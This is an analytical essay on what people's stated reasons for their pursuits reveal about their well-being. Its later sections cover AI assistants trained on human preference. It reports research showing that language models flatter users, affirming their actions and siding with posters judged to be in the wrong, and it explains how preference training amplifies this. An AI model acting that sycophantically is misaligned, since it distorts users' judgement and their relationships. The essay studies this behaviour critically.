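The counsellor's wording clearly has some effect on what clients say. In a 2010 experiment, Lisa Hagen Glynn and Theresa Moyers had counsellors alternate within a single session between trying to draw out change talk and neutrally exploring when and why the client drank. Clients produced more change talk when counsellors were trying to draw it out. The link is weaker across ordinary sessions. In the 2018 analysis, clients' talk leaned only slightly more towards change when counsellors kept more closely to the method (a correlation of 0.11). Clients evidently contribute a good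 deal themselves, and some would be hard to influence.

These studies measured behaviour such as drinking, not welfare, though most heavy drinkers would presumably be better off drinking less. They still give the runner's friend reason to give little weight to her praise of running if he loves it himself and asks eager questions about it. But he should take it seriously if she mentions, despite his enthusiasm, that she dreads the winter.

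### The trouble with aiming at happiness

In *The Methods of Ethics* (1874), the philosopher Henry Sidgwick described what he called the fundamental paradox of hedonism: "the impulse towards pleasure, if too predominant, defeats its own aim." He meant mainly the pleasures of activity. A player who doesn't care about winning misses most of the excitement of a game, and a scholar who thinks constantly about how much he is enjoying his research won't become absorbed in it. Sidgwick didn't think this refuted hedonism, because a sensible hedonist can choose a pursuit for the pleasure it brings and then stop thinking about pleasure while he does it.

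Sidgwick relied on observation and common sense. Jonathan Schooler, Dan Ariely and George Loewenstein tested the idea in *The Pursuit and Assessment of Happiness Can Be Self-Defeating* (2003). They played people Stravinsky's *The Rite of Spring*, which is neither plainly pleasant nor unpleasant. They told some listeners to make themselves as happy as they could, and others to keep track of how happy they were. Both groups ended up less happy than people who just listened. The researchers also surveyed people about New Year's Eve in 1999, and those with the grandest expectations tended to be the most disappointed. The survey is weaker evidence, because people who expect a wonderful evening have more room for disappointment whether or not they spend it trying to be happy.

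In the first study in *Can Seeking Happiness Make People Unhappy?* (2011), Iris Mauss and colleagues asked women how strongly they agreed with several statements, including that something might be wrong with them if they didn't feel happy. Among women with little stress in their lives, those who agreed more had lower well-being and more symptoms of depression, but there was no such link among women under heavy stress. Mauss and colleagues suggest that people expect to be happy when life is going well, and blame themselves if they aren't.

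In the second study, some women read a fake newspaper article about the importance of happiness, and the rest read a similar article that didn't mention it. They then watched either a happy film clip or a sad one. The article about happiness made women enjoy the happy clip less, apparently because they were disappointed with their own reactions, but it didn't change how they reacted to the sad clip. Disappointment about not being happy makes a person less happy, whereas a student's disappointment with her marks wouldn't lower them.

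Each of these studies had fewer than 70 participants, all women, and later work has narrowed the conclusion. Brett Ford and colleagues reported in 2015 that motivation to pursue happiness was linked to lower well-being in the United States, had no clear link to well-being in Germany, and was linked to higher well-being in Russia and East Asia, where people were more likely to pursue happiness through other people. Lahnna Catalino and colleagues found in 2014 that Americans who arrange their days to include things they enjoy, roughly as Sidgwick would have advised, tend to be better off.

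In *Unpacking the Pursuit of Happiness* (2024), Felicia Zerwas and colleagues distinguished aspiring to happiness (treating it as an important goal) from being concerned about it (repeatedly judging whether one is happy enough). The earlier questionnaire had combined the two. Across 1,815 participants, concern was associated with lower well-being, but aspiration wasn't. People high in concern tended to feel bad about their own feelings, even during pleasant events. The data are correlational, and unhappy people have more reason to worry about happiness.

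Thinking about what a pursuit is for can also make people give up sooner. In *When Thinking About Goals Undermines Goal Pursuit* (2012), Ayelet Fishbach and Jinhee Choi asked people who were about to use a treadmill at a university gym to think about either their goals for the workout or the experience of exercising. Those who thought about their goals planned to run for longer but ran for less time.

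Suppose, then, that the runner had said "I do it to be happy". She might have meant the same as "I enjoy it", since people use these phrases loosely. But "I enjoy it" refers to something she already gets from running, while "I do it to be happy" could be true of someone who is miserable on every run and hopes running will eventually help. Her answer may also mean that she isn't happy now, or that she checks after each run whether it has worked. Her friend could ask what she thinks after a run that doesn't cheer her up. If she says "some days are like that", happiness seems to be only an aspiration. If she wonders what is wrong with her, she sounds more like the people in Zerwas and colleagues' study who were concerned about happiness, and her friend has some reason to think she is doing less well.

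### Answering for an audience

People also adjust their explanations to suit whoever is asking. Ara Norenzayan and Norbert Schwarz showed this in *Telling What They Want to Know* (1999) by asking people to explain a mass murder. Those who received the questionnaire on the letterhead of an institute for personality research said more about the murderer's character, while those who received it on the letterhead of an institute for social research said more about his circumstances. They weren't necessarily insincere, because both kinds of explanation were available and people normally try to tell a questioner what he wants to know. The runner could likewise truthfully tell her doctor that she runs for her heart and her training partner that she runs for company.

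People answer differently when the listener will judge the answer. Philip Tetlock and his colleagues found that people who expect to justify their opinions to someone whose views they know tend to move towards those views. If they don't know the listener's views, they often think more carefully and see more sides of the question. But if they have already committed themselves, they mostly look for ways to defend what they have done. Most people who have pursued something for a long time have committed to it quite publicly, so the law student's friend should expect a defence of law school.

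A considered answer also sounds better than a hunch. *Humans and LLMs rate deliberation as superior to intuition* reports experiments in which readers rated the reasoning of people described as deliberating carefully above that of people described as answering intuitively, even when both had the same score on a reasoning test. A man who has fished for thirty years because he likes it may therefore feel that he should give a more impressive reason, and start talking about patience and the natural world.

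Privacy doesn't remove the whole problem, because people also want to think well of themselves. Philip Brenner and John DeLamater compared students' reports of exercise with records from the university gym. Students who answered an ordinary survey question exaggerated how often they had been, even though no interviewer was present. Students who sent text messages about whatever they were doing, without being told that exercise was the topic, were much more accurate. Brenner and DeLamater think the survey question prompted students to report what kind of person they were. Such an answer may express something true and important about a student even if it overstates how often they exercise.

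### What different questions invite

Asking a runner "Why do you run?" lets her mention guilt, her training partner or nothing much, but it also encourages her to justify running with a respectable reason that is easy to put into words. Asking what running feels like seems safer. Wilson and colleagues cite evidence that attending to a feeling without trying to explain it doesn't disrupt people's attitudes the way analysing reasons does.

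"What do you like about it?" takes for granted that she likes something about it. Almost anyone can think of an answer, so the answer carries little information. In the invented example used earlier, 60 per cent of people for whom running was good replied to "why?" by saying that they enjoyed it, compared with 20 per cent of the rest, a likelihood ratio of 3. Suppose that when someone asks what they like about running, 95 per cent of the first group and 80 per cent of the second can name something they enjoy. The ratio for naming something is then

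0.95 / 0.80 ≈ 1.2,

which is hardly worth having. But the ratio for failing to name anything is

0.05 / 0.20 = 0.25,

which cuts a listener's odds that running is good for her to a quarter. With "why?", failing to mention enjoyment has a ratio of 0.40 / 0.80, or 0.5, and only halves them. A leading question is therefore most useful when the person can't give the answer it leads to. The pianist's friend could reasonably ask what she likes about playing and pay most attention to a long pause.

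To answer "Would you go on if nobody knew?", a person has to imagine the pursuit without admiration or blame. If a law student says he would never have applied if he couldn't tell anyone, his friend has learned something that "why?" would probably not have revealed. But his answer is a prediction, and his friend is still an audience for it. A "no" isn't always a bad sign either. Someone who cooks elaborate dinners might well stop if nobody could know about them, because she likes feeding her friends. It would be better to ask about something that has happened, such as whether a runner still went out during the fortnight when her watch was broken and she couldn't post her times.

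A friend can also avoid asking for reasons. In the experiments in *This outcome feels right!*, people rated how attractive options were and in a later session saw a coin flip pick one. They felt better about the result when the coin picked the option they had rated more highly. The coin didn't clearly help them choose, since their final decisions matched their earlier preferences no better than the decisions of people who hadn't used one. But if the law student tossed a coin between law and nursing and was visibly disappointed when it picked law, his friend would learn something about what he wants without making him defend it.

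## What do AI assistants go by now, and what could stated reasons add?

Many people now put questions like the law student's to AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. These assistants run on large language models, programs that generate text after training on enormous amounts of writing. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung et al., 2025) cites surveys and usage data suggesting that up to a fifth of these models' users regularly ask them for personal advice. An assistant told "I'll be happy once I'm a lawyer" is in much the same position as the student's friend, except that its developers have trained it largely on which answers people like.

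### Training on what people prefer

Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback. Raters compare responses to the same message and say which they prefer, and training then makes responses like the preferred ones more likely. Developers often do this by fitting a second model that gives each response a score, r. In the standard version, the probability that a rater prefers response A to response B is

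P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

Suppose the student asks whether law is right for him. Response A tells him that he obviously has the drive for it, and response B asks what he expects an ordinary working day to be like. If 60 per cent of raters prefer A, the two scores will differ by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. Developers then adjust the assistant to produce high-scoring responses, with a penalty for moving too far from how it answered before. If β is the strength of the penalty, the best compromise between score and penalty multiplies the odds of A against B by

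e^((r_A − r_B)/β) = (0.6/0.4)^(1/β).

If β is 0.1, this comes to 1.5¹⁰, or about 58. An assistant that gave the two responses equally often before training would now give A about 98% of the time. These numbers are invented, and real training doesn't reach the exact optimum, but they show how a mild preference among raters can lead an assistant to give one response almost every time. The calculation doesn't include whether the student is later glad he studied law.

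Anderson and colleagues think this method works well when people can judge success immediately, for example by running the code they asked for. They contrast this with personal advice, imagining a user who keeps asking for reassurance about someone's ambiguous romantic signals. "They're probably just busy" may be a good answer once, but hearing it for weeks could keep the user from facing the truth. Raters who compare single responses would never notice this problem.

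Companies also have commercial reasons to care whether people keep using an assistant, even if a user would be better off using it less. Outcomes such as regret appear long after a conversation, when it is hard to tell which response contributed to them. Developers therefore tend to rely on signals they can collect quickly and in large numbers.

### Agreement that people like

Anderson and colleagues expect this kind of training to produce sycophancy, which they define as unjustified agreement or endorsement. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, measured how common it is. Across 11 models, AI responses affirmed what users had done or planned to do 49 per cent more often than human ones did. The researchers also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum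 had judged all of these posters to be in the wrong, but the models sided with the poster in 51 per cent of cases.

The forum's verdicts may reflect its users' norms, although the main results held up against other human judgements. These tests are from 2025, and developers have released many newer models since, so the exact rates may not apply to current assistants.

An assistant can also be sycophantic by disagreeing. If a user writes "I think I did something wrong" and the assistant answers "You did what's right for you", it has contradicted her but probably told her what she hoped to hear. Similarly, if the pianist told an assistant that she practises only out of guilt, it might praise her dedication, and she would have no particular reason to object.

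Cheng and colleagues then tested how such answers affect people. In the most realistic of their three experiments, 800 Americans recalled a real conflict, such as one about leaving somebody out, and discussed it over eight exchanges with one of two versions of GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's most widely used models. One version agreed with the user and the other disagreed. On a seven-point scale, people who talked to the agreeing version rated themselves 1.04 points more in the right than those who talked to the disagreeing one, and were 0.49 points less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship. Yet they rated the quality of its responses about 9 per cent higher, and their likelihood of using it again for similar questions 13 per cent higher.

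The effects on judgement were larger in the other two experiments, in which 1,605 people imagined being in a conflict and read a single reply. In one of these experiments, participants who believed a person had written the reply trusted it more than those who believed it came from an AI. But the reply influenced both groups' views of the conflict about equally, so being sceptical of AI doesn't seem to protect people much.

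The experiments don't show how far an agreeing assistant moves people from what they would have thought by themselves. In the 2025 preprint by Cheng, Lee and colleagues, the researchers told the disagreeing version of GPT-4o to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", so they were comparing a flattering assistant with a harshly critical one. They had no neutral version, partly because people often took neutral replies as agreement.

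The experiments also didn't measure welfare. Making up with a friend is usually good for a person, but someone whose friend makes endless demands may be better off letting the friendship end. The "dependence" in the title refers to people's trust in the model and their intention to return, which fall short of a harmful habit. The experiments still show that people can prefer the answer that makes them less likely to see their own mistakes, so their approval is a poor guide to whether an answer improved their judgement.

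### Advice that people follow without faring better

Luettgau and colleagues did measure well-being. They randomly assigned a representative sample of 2,302 people in the UK to one of nine kinds of 20-minute conversation with GPT-4o. In eight, people discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships. These varied in how strongly the instructions stressed safety, whether the advice was meant to be practical or general, and whether the model had information about the user. In the ninth, people talked about their hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6 per cent of those who discussed a problem said they had followed the model's advice, compared with 59.5 per cent of those who discussed hobbies. Even among people who had described their problem as very severe, 62 per cent said they had followed it.

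This may not mean that the advice was good. People who had discussed a problem were no better off at follow-up than people who had discussed hobbies, as measured by a well-being score that combined ten questionnaires about mood and health. The difference was −0.02, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.07 to 0.04. They were also no more likely to say that the advice had made them feel better.

Right after the conversation, those who had discussed a problem felt slightly worse than the hobby group (a difference of −0.09). A developer who judged the conversations by users' mood at the end would have rated the ones about hobbies higher, although their advantage disappeared within three weeks.

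People who followed the advice gained more than people who ignored it, but this was just as true of advice about hobbies. The advice may have helped in both cases. Or people who were already improving their lives may have been more willing to act on suggestions, or those who wanted to please the researchers may have reported that they followed the advice and felt better.

The study can't show that a conversation with a chatbot is useless, because every participant had one. It also tested only one conversation with one model, with an extra filter for harmful advice, and relied on people's own reports of what they did. For the law student, the biggest limitation is the follow-up period. If he had taken advice to switch to nursing, he might still have been filling in the application form three weeks later. The study is good evidence that people's readiness to follow advice is a poor guide to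 whether it will benefit them, but much weaker evidence about the advice's long-term effects on them.

In half the advice conditions, the model had access to the user's demographic details, questionnaire responses and answers to questions about the problem. This raised the share of people who followed the advice from 73.6 to 77.7 per cent. It also improved well-being at follow-up by 0.05 compared with the other advice conditions, though not beyond the level of the hobby group. Knowing more about a person may help a little. But the study didn't separate what people said about their problem from facts such as their age, so it doesn't show whether their reasons made any difference.

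People don't always do what a chatbot tells them, either. *Tailored to you* (2026), a study of personalised assistants, cites an experiment by Landes and colleagues in which few people adopted moral advice that came with a bad justification. This is mildly reassuring, but a fluent model can presumably give good justifications for bad advice.

### Judging an assistant by what happens later

Anderson and colleagues want companies to offer at least one mode trained and evaluated for users' long-term well-being. Users would choose whether to turn it on, and could also choose a role for the assistant: a concierge does what the user asks, a collaborator thinks the problem through with her, and a coach challenges her. If the runner asked for a marathon plan, a concierge would write one, while a coach might first ask about her knees. The coach would have to explain any objection briefly, citing her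 own goals or the evidence, and she could overrule it.

To judge such a mode, a company could ask willing users days or weeks later whether they regretted a decision, saw their situation more clearly or had made progress towards their goals. Anderson and colleagues also suggest existing questionnaires about life satisfaction and flourishing for research studies. They describe three kinds of training signal:

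- The cheapest is to score single responses for features that psychologists associate with well-being, such as offering sympathy without endorsing the user's view. Researchers would first have to check that these features really do predict good outcomes.
- A more expensive option is to train a model to predict from part of a conversation how things will eventually turn out.
- The most expensive is to compare whole conversations by their results, preferring those that led to less regret.

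This is a proposal, not an experiment, and Anderson and colleagues discuss several objections to it. An assistant that challenges people may seem intrusive or moralizing, so they would leave the ordinary mode in place. Follow-up questions may produce noisy answers and threaten privacy, so they would ask only volunteers and collect as little as possible. In response to possible worries about paternalism, they rely on users' freedom to choose and overrule the mode, but admit that defaults and labels can still steer people. Cheng and colleagues' results suggest a further difficulty. If people prefer an assistant that agrees with them, those who most need a coach may be the least likely to choose one.

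Delayed outcomes are also imperfect measures of welfare. A person may not regret a bad decision because she has talked herself into being content with it, as Gilbert and colleagues' work on the psychological immune system would lead us to expect. Progress can mislead too. The pianist practises every night and is presumably improving, so an assistant judged by her progress would seem to serve her very well. But she practises out of guilt, and someone would have to ask her why she practises to find that out.

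### Assistants that ask about goals and values

Some assistants already ask users what they value. *GROW* (Shah, Lalwani and Salam, 2026) describes a chatbot that coaches university students. The chatbot asks about their studies, personality and values, then helps them turn a vague intention into a specific goal with a deadline. It uses their values to explain why the goal matters, and returns to those values when they run into difficulty. The approach draws on acceptance and commitment therapy, which encourages people to act on their values even when they have unpleasant thoughts or feelings.

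The researchers interviewed psychologists and university staff about the system, then gave it to 30 undergraduates for a week to see how they experienced and used it. This is a sensible start, but a student can like talking about her values without benefiting from it, and a week is too short to tell whether a goal was worth adopting.

*Informing Robot Wellbeing Coach Design through Longitudinal Analysis of Human-AI Dialogue* (Shah, Lalwani and colleagues, 2026) analysed 4,352 messages between 38 students and a similar coach, also over a week. The coach was a text chatbot, but the researchers hoped its conversations would help people design robots. They classified the students' messages and found that students expressed their own preferences or limits in 10.5 per cent of them, negotiated over a suggestion in 5.8 per cent, and simply accepted one in 4.9 per cent. The researchers gave students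 a depression questionnaire to screen out anyone with severe symptoms, not to see whether the coach helped.

In the messages, people sometimes give reasons without being asked. One student rejected a plan to finish her assignments by 9 p.m., explaining, "It gives me pressure." A coach that recorded only whether she met her deadline would have missed this reason, which suggests she may have been working under the kind of pressure that tends to go with lower well-being.

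*Designing KRIYA* (Zhu, Yoo and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype health app meant to get users asking about patterns in their sleep and exercise. The app invites them to set a comfortable range for the day instead of a single target. In the evening, it suggests possible explanations if they fell outside the range. It is designed to prompt the question "Why might this have happened?" rather than "Did I fail?" Eighteen students tried it in hour-long interviews and rated it as usable and appropriate. But the sleep and exercise data were made up, so the interviews couldn't show whether using the app improves anyone's life. Explaining a bad night's sleep is also different from giving a reason for a pursuit. A student who says "I slept badly because I had an exam" hasn't explained why they want the degree.

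Researchers can measure welfare when they set out to do so. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) reports a randomised trial of an AI well-being app across several institutions. Users improved very slightly in well-being, calm and positive emotion compared with the control group (standardised effects of 0.04). Depression, anxiety and stress didn't change significantly. People used the app for only about 5 to 20 minutes a week, so a large effect would have been surprising. The trial tested the app as a whole, so it doesn't show what asking for reasons would add.

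An earlier project, *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024), used interviews about values for a more ambitious purpose, to collect judgements that developers can train models on. A chatbot asked people how an AI should answer difficult questions, such as a request for advice about abortion, and why. It summarized each person's value on a card. Participants then compared cards and judged which value was wiser in a particular situation. The resulting "moral graph" records these judgements.

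They tried the method with 500 Americans, and 89.1 per cent felt it had represented them well. This is a good sign for the interviews, but feeling well represented is itself a kind of approval. They also meant the method to find values that a model should follow with everybody, whereas the runner's friend wants to know what is good for one person. In *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025), the three researchers and others argued for building similar descriptions of people's values into institutions as well as AI systems, but they didn't test whether this makes individual users better off.

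### What developers say they want

Developers' policies already go beyond approval. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out the values and behaviour that Anthropic wants its AI assistant, Claude, to have. It says Claude should care about users' long-term flourishing as well as their immediate interests, and should avoid flattery. It also allows forms of reliance that a person would endorse on reflection. For example, someone who asks for a piece of code may not want to learn how to write it. Anthropic uses the document in training but warns that Claude's outputs may not always live up to it.

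OpenAI publishes a similar document, the Model Spec. Its 2025 versions said the assistant is there to help users, not to flatter them or always agree with them. In October 2025, OpenAI added guidance about supporting people's ties with others and not encouraging emotional reliance on the assistant.

An assistant can't apply a test like reflective endorsement without some idea of what the user is trying to achieve. Suppose the law student asks it to write an essay for him, leaving aside whether this would be cheating. If he is studying law because he wants to argue cases, he would probably regret never having learned to build an argument. If he only wants the qualification, he might not mind. His request is the same in both cases, but his reason for studying law gives the assistant some evidence about which kind of help he would endorse.

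### What reasons could add to the other signals

| Signal | Cost | Delay | What it measures most directly | How an assistant could score well without helping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of a response | Very low | Seconds | Whether the user likes the response | By flattering her |
| Continued use | Very low | Days or weeks | Whether she comes back | By encouraging a habit |
| Delayed outcomes | High | Weeks to years | Regret, progress or how she says she is faring | By steering her towards easy goals or making her content with bad ones |
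| Stated reasons | Low | None | What she says makes the pursuit worthwhile | By asking questions that draw out impressive reasons |

Stated reasons are most useful when the other signals look the same. Imagine two pianists who both like an assistant's practice reminders, use it every day and steadily improve. One says she loves the music, and the other says she would feel guilty if she stopped. Sezer and colleagues found that motives such as guilt tend to go with more distress but not with less progress, so the second pianist's answer is a modest warning of possible distress, which her approval and progress would not reveal.

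Reasons can also help a developer decide which outcomes to measure, since nobody can follow up on everything that might matter in a person's life. If the runner says she enjoys running, an assistant could later ask how her last run felt. If the law student expects to be happy as a lawyer, asking how he feels on an ordinary day after he qualifies would be more useful than asking whether he passed his exams. These questions check whether a pursuit gives the person what they want from it, which a general question about life satisfaction could easily miss.

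But if developers rewarded an assistant whenever users gave good reasons, those reasons would probably become less reliable as evidence. Training would favour questions such as "What do you love about it?", and users would say more often that they love running without enjoying their runs any more than before. Human counsellors can draw out the statements they hope to hear, and an assistant could do the same in millions of conversations. So it seems safer to use what users say about their pursuits to interpret other evidence than as a score to train on.

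None of these studies tested whether the reasons users give an assistant predict how well they later fare, or whether an assistant that considered those reasons would benefit them more. To answer the first question, researchers could record people's reasons when they ask for advice, measure their well-being several months later, and check whether the reasons improved on predictions based on their initial well-being and how much they liked the advice. To answer the second, researchers could randomly give only some assistants access to users' reasons.

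Either study would have to be fairly large. If reasons had a correlation of only 0.1 with later well-being after controlling for the other information, researchers would need about 780 people for an 80 per cent chance of detecting it at the usual level of significance. Luettgau and colleagues' trial had easily enough participants, but the one-week trial of GROW had 30.

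## How should an assistant weigh a user's stated reasons?

Suppose the law student writes to an assistant: "Can you make me a six-week study plan for my contract law exam? It's a slog, but I'll be happy once I'm a lawyer." The assistant should mostly write him a good study plan. But his reason for doing the degree, even mentioned in passing, could affect what goes into the plan, whether the assistant asks him anything, and what it looks out for if he comes back.

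### Noting and sorting the reason

The assistant should first record the user's reason in his own words. A summary could easily turn "I'll be happy once I'm a lawyer" into "motivated by career success", which leaves out his forecast that he will be happy, and a later conversation could check that forecast. Shah and colleagues recommend that a student coach remember people's goals and follow up on them, but treat its summaries as starting points for reflection, not diagnoses. A dated quotation from the student would help the coach do both, and he could correct it if he changed his mind.

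If he had given no reason, the assistant shouldn't have demanded one. He wants to start revising, and having to justify a pursuit can change how a person feels about it. But the assistant also shouldn't assume it can guess his reason. In *ThoughtTrace*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) had 1,058 people do everyday tasks with one of 20 language models and privately note why they sent their messages and what they thought of the replies. One person who asked what looked like an ordinary question about preparing for a trip had privately noted that they were an inexperienced traveller and anxious about going abroad. Even leading models had difficulty inferring such notes from the conversations. A person's reasons for spending years on a degree are presumably no easier to guess than their reasons for sending a message.

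The assistant should next sort the reason as present enjoyment, expected happiness, value, guilt or outside pressure. The student's reason is expected happiness, though "slog" suggests that he isn't enjoying himself much now. An assistant should keep guilt and outside pressure apart, although psychologists often average them into one score. A student who would be ashamed to give up has a different problem from one whose father is paying the fees. In the questionnaire used in *Psychological mediators of the relations between goal motives, physical activity and well-being*, answers about enjoyment and importance were consistent with each other (a reliability of 0.79, where 1 is perfect), but answers about guilt and pressure were not (0.36).

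### Can a language model recognize a reason?

In *Large language models accurately identify decision reasons in verbal reports*, Fuławka, Hertwig and Wulff (2026) tested this with choices between lotteries. One pair offered a 0.1 per cent chance of €6,000 or a 0.2 per cent chance of €3,000. Eighty-six German-speaking participants made 20 such choices and explained each one in a few lines.

The researchers had listed 47 possible reasons, such as avoiding a loss, and turned each into a rule that picks a lottery. A language model read every explanation and rated from 0 to 100 how confident it was that the person had used each reason. The researchers kept the reasons rated 80 or higher and checked which lottery the most rules picked. In 95 per cent of trials, it was the one the person had chosen.

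This mainly shows that the model could interpret people's explanations. People gave these after choosing, so even an invented reason would have favoured the chosen lottery. Explanations like those in Nisbett and Wilson's experiment, where people praised the right-hand stockings they had chosen, would also have done well on this test.

A more informative test is whether people's explanations of some choices help to predict others. Fuławka and colleagues repeatedly set aside a fifth of the choices and predicted them from the rest. Predictions based on the written explanations were between 0 and 3.5 percentage points more accurate than predictions based only on which reasons fitted the choices. They also relied on fewer reasons, effectively about 25 instead of 40. So the explanations contained information that the choices didn't, but it improved the predictions only slightly.

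*Rethinking Think-Aloud in the Age of Language Models* partly avoids the problem of invented explanations by using 44,038 transcripts of people talking while they made risky choices. Language models that analysed the transcripts predicted the choices better than standard psychological models. But people who think aloud may state their choice before making it, which would make prediction easy.

Choosing a lottery is very different from choosing a career. In *Computational Analysis of 100K Choice Dilemmas*, Bhatia, van Baal and colleagues (2025) studied more realistic decisions, mostly from a Reddit forum where people ask for advice. They used GPT-3.5, now a very old model, to list the pros and cons of each option. When 49 people checked its output for 100 of the posts, they judged about 90 per cent of the listed pros and cons accurate.

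In two further studies, about 300 people each listed their thoughts about one of these dilemmas, said which option they preferred, and marked each thought as a cost or benefit of either option. A language model marked the same thoughts. Its judgements of which option a person's thoughts favoured correlated with the person's own at 0.66 and 0.47. The participants' marks explained 42 and 32 per cent of the variation in their preferences, while the model's explained only 34 and 17 per cent. The participants evidently knew something about their thoughts that the model couldn't tell from the words. If the student says that law is "all my family talks about", the assistant would do better to ask him whether that is a good thing than to decide for itself.

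None of these studies examined whether people were better off with what they chose. Fuławka and colleagues also excluded reasons too vague to turn into a rule, such as going with a feeling, which is the kind of reason the runner and the pianist give. In TU Dresden's *New TUD study* (2026), Fuławka suggests that people's explanations may be especially valuable for complex decisions, such as medical and financial ones. Even if he is right, an assistant can fully understand what the student says without knowing whether that is what moves him, or whether law will make him happy.

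In the lottery study, people's reasons depended much more on which lotteries they were choosing between than on who was choosing. If the same is true of pursuits, the student's reason for studying law may reveal little about why he plays football. The assistant's notes should therefore record it as his reason for studying law, not as a fact about his character.

### Finding the weakest condition

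The assistant can then consider which of the three conditions is most likely to fail and look for a second kind of evidence about that condition.

| What the user says | Condition to doubt first | What else to look for |
|---|---|---|
| "I enjoy it" | Delivery, because memory can exaggerate enjoyment | How the last session felt |
| "I'll be happy once I'm a lawyer" | Delivery, because he has never done the job | What ordinary days of study are like, and any experience of legal work |
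| "It matters to me" | Accuracy, because it is a respectable thing to say | What the user has done for it when it was inconvenient |
| "I'd feel guilty if I stopped" | Value, because relief may be all the pursuit gives | Whether the user ever likes doing it |
| "My father expects it" | Value, because the aim may not be the user's own | What the user does when the father isn't watching |

The assistant should pay attention to how the law student describes ordinary days. He might say that he stayed in the library until it closed because he wanted to know how a case ended, or that he read the same page four times. Either would be fairly good evidence of how his studies are going for him now. It would be weaker evidence about his forecast of life as a lawyer, because a person can hate exams and like clients. Still, lawyers spend much of their time reading documents, so a student who can't bear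 to read them has some reason to worry about the job.

### Combining two reports

Suppose the student had given a more encouraging reason, such as that he loves working out how a judge should decide a case, and that the assistant had previously seen a 50 per cent chance that studying law was good for him. We can give this reason a likelihood ratio of 1.5, the figure that a correlation of 0.3 between people's motives and their well-being implied for above-median scores. The odds rise from 1 to 1.5, so the chance that law is good for him rises to 1.5/2.5, or 60 per cent.

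Two weeks later, he describes a Tuesday on which he became so absorbed in a negligence case that he forgot to have lunch. Suppose that 60 per cent of students for whom law is good would describe a day like this, compared with 20 per cent of the others. That gives a likelihood ratio of 3. Multiplying the two ratios gives

1 × 1.5 × 3 = 4.5,

or a chance of 4.5/5.5, about 82 per cent. These figures are only illustrative, since nobody has measured how often such students say either thing.

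The student's actual words should get a likelihood ratio closer to 1, because people can hope to be happy later whether or not law suits them. A ratio of 1.1 would raise the chance that law suits him only from 50 to 52 per cent, so the assistant would have to rely almost entirely on how he describes his days.

Even in the more encouraging case, 82 per cent is probably too high. Multiplying the ratios is correct only if, once we know whether law is good for him, the first report makes the second no more or less likely. But both reports may reflect the same good mood, or he may think of himself as a born lawyer and describe both his motives and his Tuesdays in a way that fits.

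Suppose that half the students who give the encouraging reason would also describe an absorbing day whatever their days were like, because it fits how they see themselves. The other half describe their days as they find them, with the same 60 and 20 per cent as before. If law is good for a student who gave the encouraging reason, the chance that he describes an absorbing day is

0.5 + (0.5 × 0.6) = 0.8.

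If law isn't good for him, the chance is

0.5 + (0.5 × 0.2) = 0.6.

The second report therefore has a ratio of only 0.8/0.6, or about 1.33. The odds become 1.5 × 1.33 = 2, so the chance that law is good for him is 67 per cent rather than 82. If every student's second report repeated the first, the chance would stay at 60 per cent.

In this example, a disappointing second report would keep its full weight as evidence. If a student who says he loves legal puzzles then describes a dreary Tuesday, his self-image can't explain that description. The likelihood ratio is 0.2/0.4, or 0.5, the same as if the reports were independent, and the chance falls to 43 per cent. So an assistant should pay particular attention when someone's description of his days doesn't fit the reason he gave.

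The assistant can also look for evidence that depends less on the user's mood or self-image. A description from another week is better evidence than a second one from the same evening, and what the user did is better evidence than how he rates it. A law student who has been reading judgments that aren't on the syllabus, for example, probably likes something about law. Negative reports call for the same caution, since two miserable messages on the night before an exam may reflect only one bad night.

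### Help, ask, mention a doubt or stay silent

An assistant planning a student's revision needs only a rough idea of how confident it is that something is wrong and how much the student could lose if it is, so it doesn't have to do these sums.

He has little to lose for now, because a six-week plan doesn't commit him to a legal career. The assistant should write the plan, and could use what he said to improve it. Since he finds contract law a slog, it might suggest short sessions built around real disputes. It might also add an optional afternoon at a courthouse or a student law clinic, which would show him some of the work he expects to enjoy. It shouldn't tell him that people often overestimate how happy they will be, which is true but won't help him revise.

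A question makes sense when it is easy to answer and could change the help the student gets. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* describes interviews an AI held with users in 159 countries. According to The Next Web's *The largest AI survey ever reveals what humans actually want*, people often began with automating emails or writing code faster. When the interviewer pressed them on what this would make possible, they said things like wanting to cook with their mothers. The student's assistant could ask what being a lawyer would let him do. If he says he wants to stand up in court, his plan could include practice at arguing cases. If he wants to afford a flat near his sister, law is only one way to do that. But he may give a nobler answer because he was pressed, so the assistant shouldn't assume that the second answer is the real one.

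A doubt about a user's stated reasons is worth mentioning when the user has a lot to lose and the evidence for the doubt has built up. Suppose a law student has said for three months that his studies are miserable, and now wants help applying for a large loan to continue. Anderson and colleagues recommend responding more strongly as the stakes rise, from a nudge to a challenge to stronger suggestions. The assistant could say, "You expect to be happy as a lawyer, but you've disliked most of this term. Would you like to talk to someone in their second year of practice before you take out the loan?" If he then decides to borrow the money, the assistant should help him fill in the form properly.

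If a user has a lot to lose but the assistant has little evidence, the assistant should ask a question rather than express a doubt. If it is fairly sure that the user hates a course module that ends in three weeks, it can usually say nothing.

The student's behavior over several conversations may also matter. Anderson and colleagues suggest watching for patterns such as repeated requests for reassurance or disrupted sleep, and telling the user about them. If the student asks for the fifth time whether it will all be worth it, the assistant could point out that he keeps asking, and ask what has made him wonder again.

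### Is it any of the assistant's business?

The student asked for a study plan, not for an opinion about his life. A friend who questions his career has usually known him for years, whereas an assistant may have read only three paragraphs from him, so he could reasonably find its questions presumptuous. Anderson and colleagues also note that heavy-handed guidance can make people resist it.

The procedure partly avoids this by starting from what he wants. He says he wants to be happy, so the assistant doesn't have to rely on its own idea of a good life to ask whether law is likely to make him happy. He can also say he has changed his mind, or that he would rather be a good lawyer than a happy one. As Scanlon points out, people can have good reasons to pursue things that won't be best for them.

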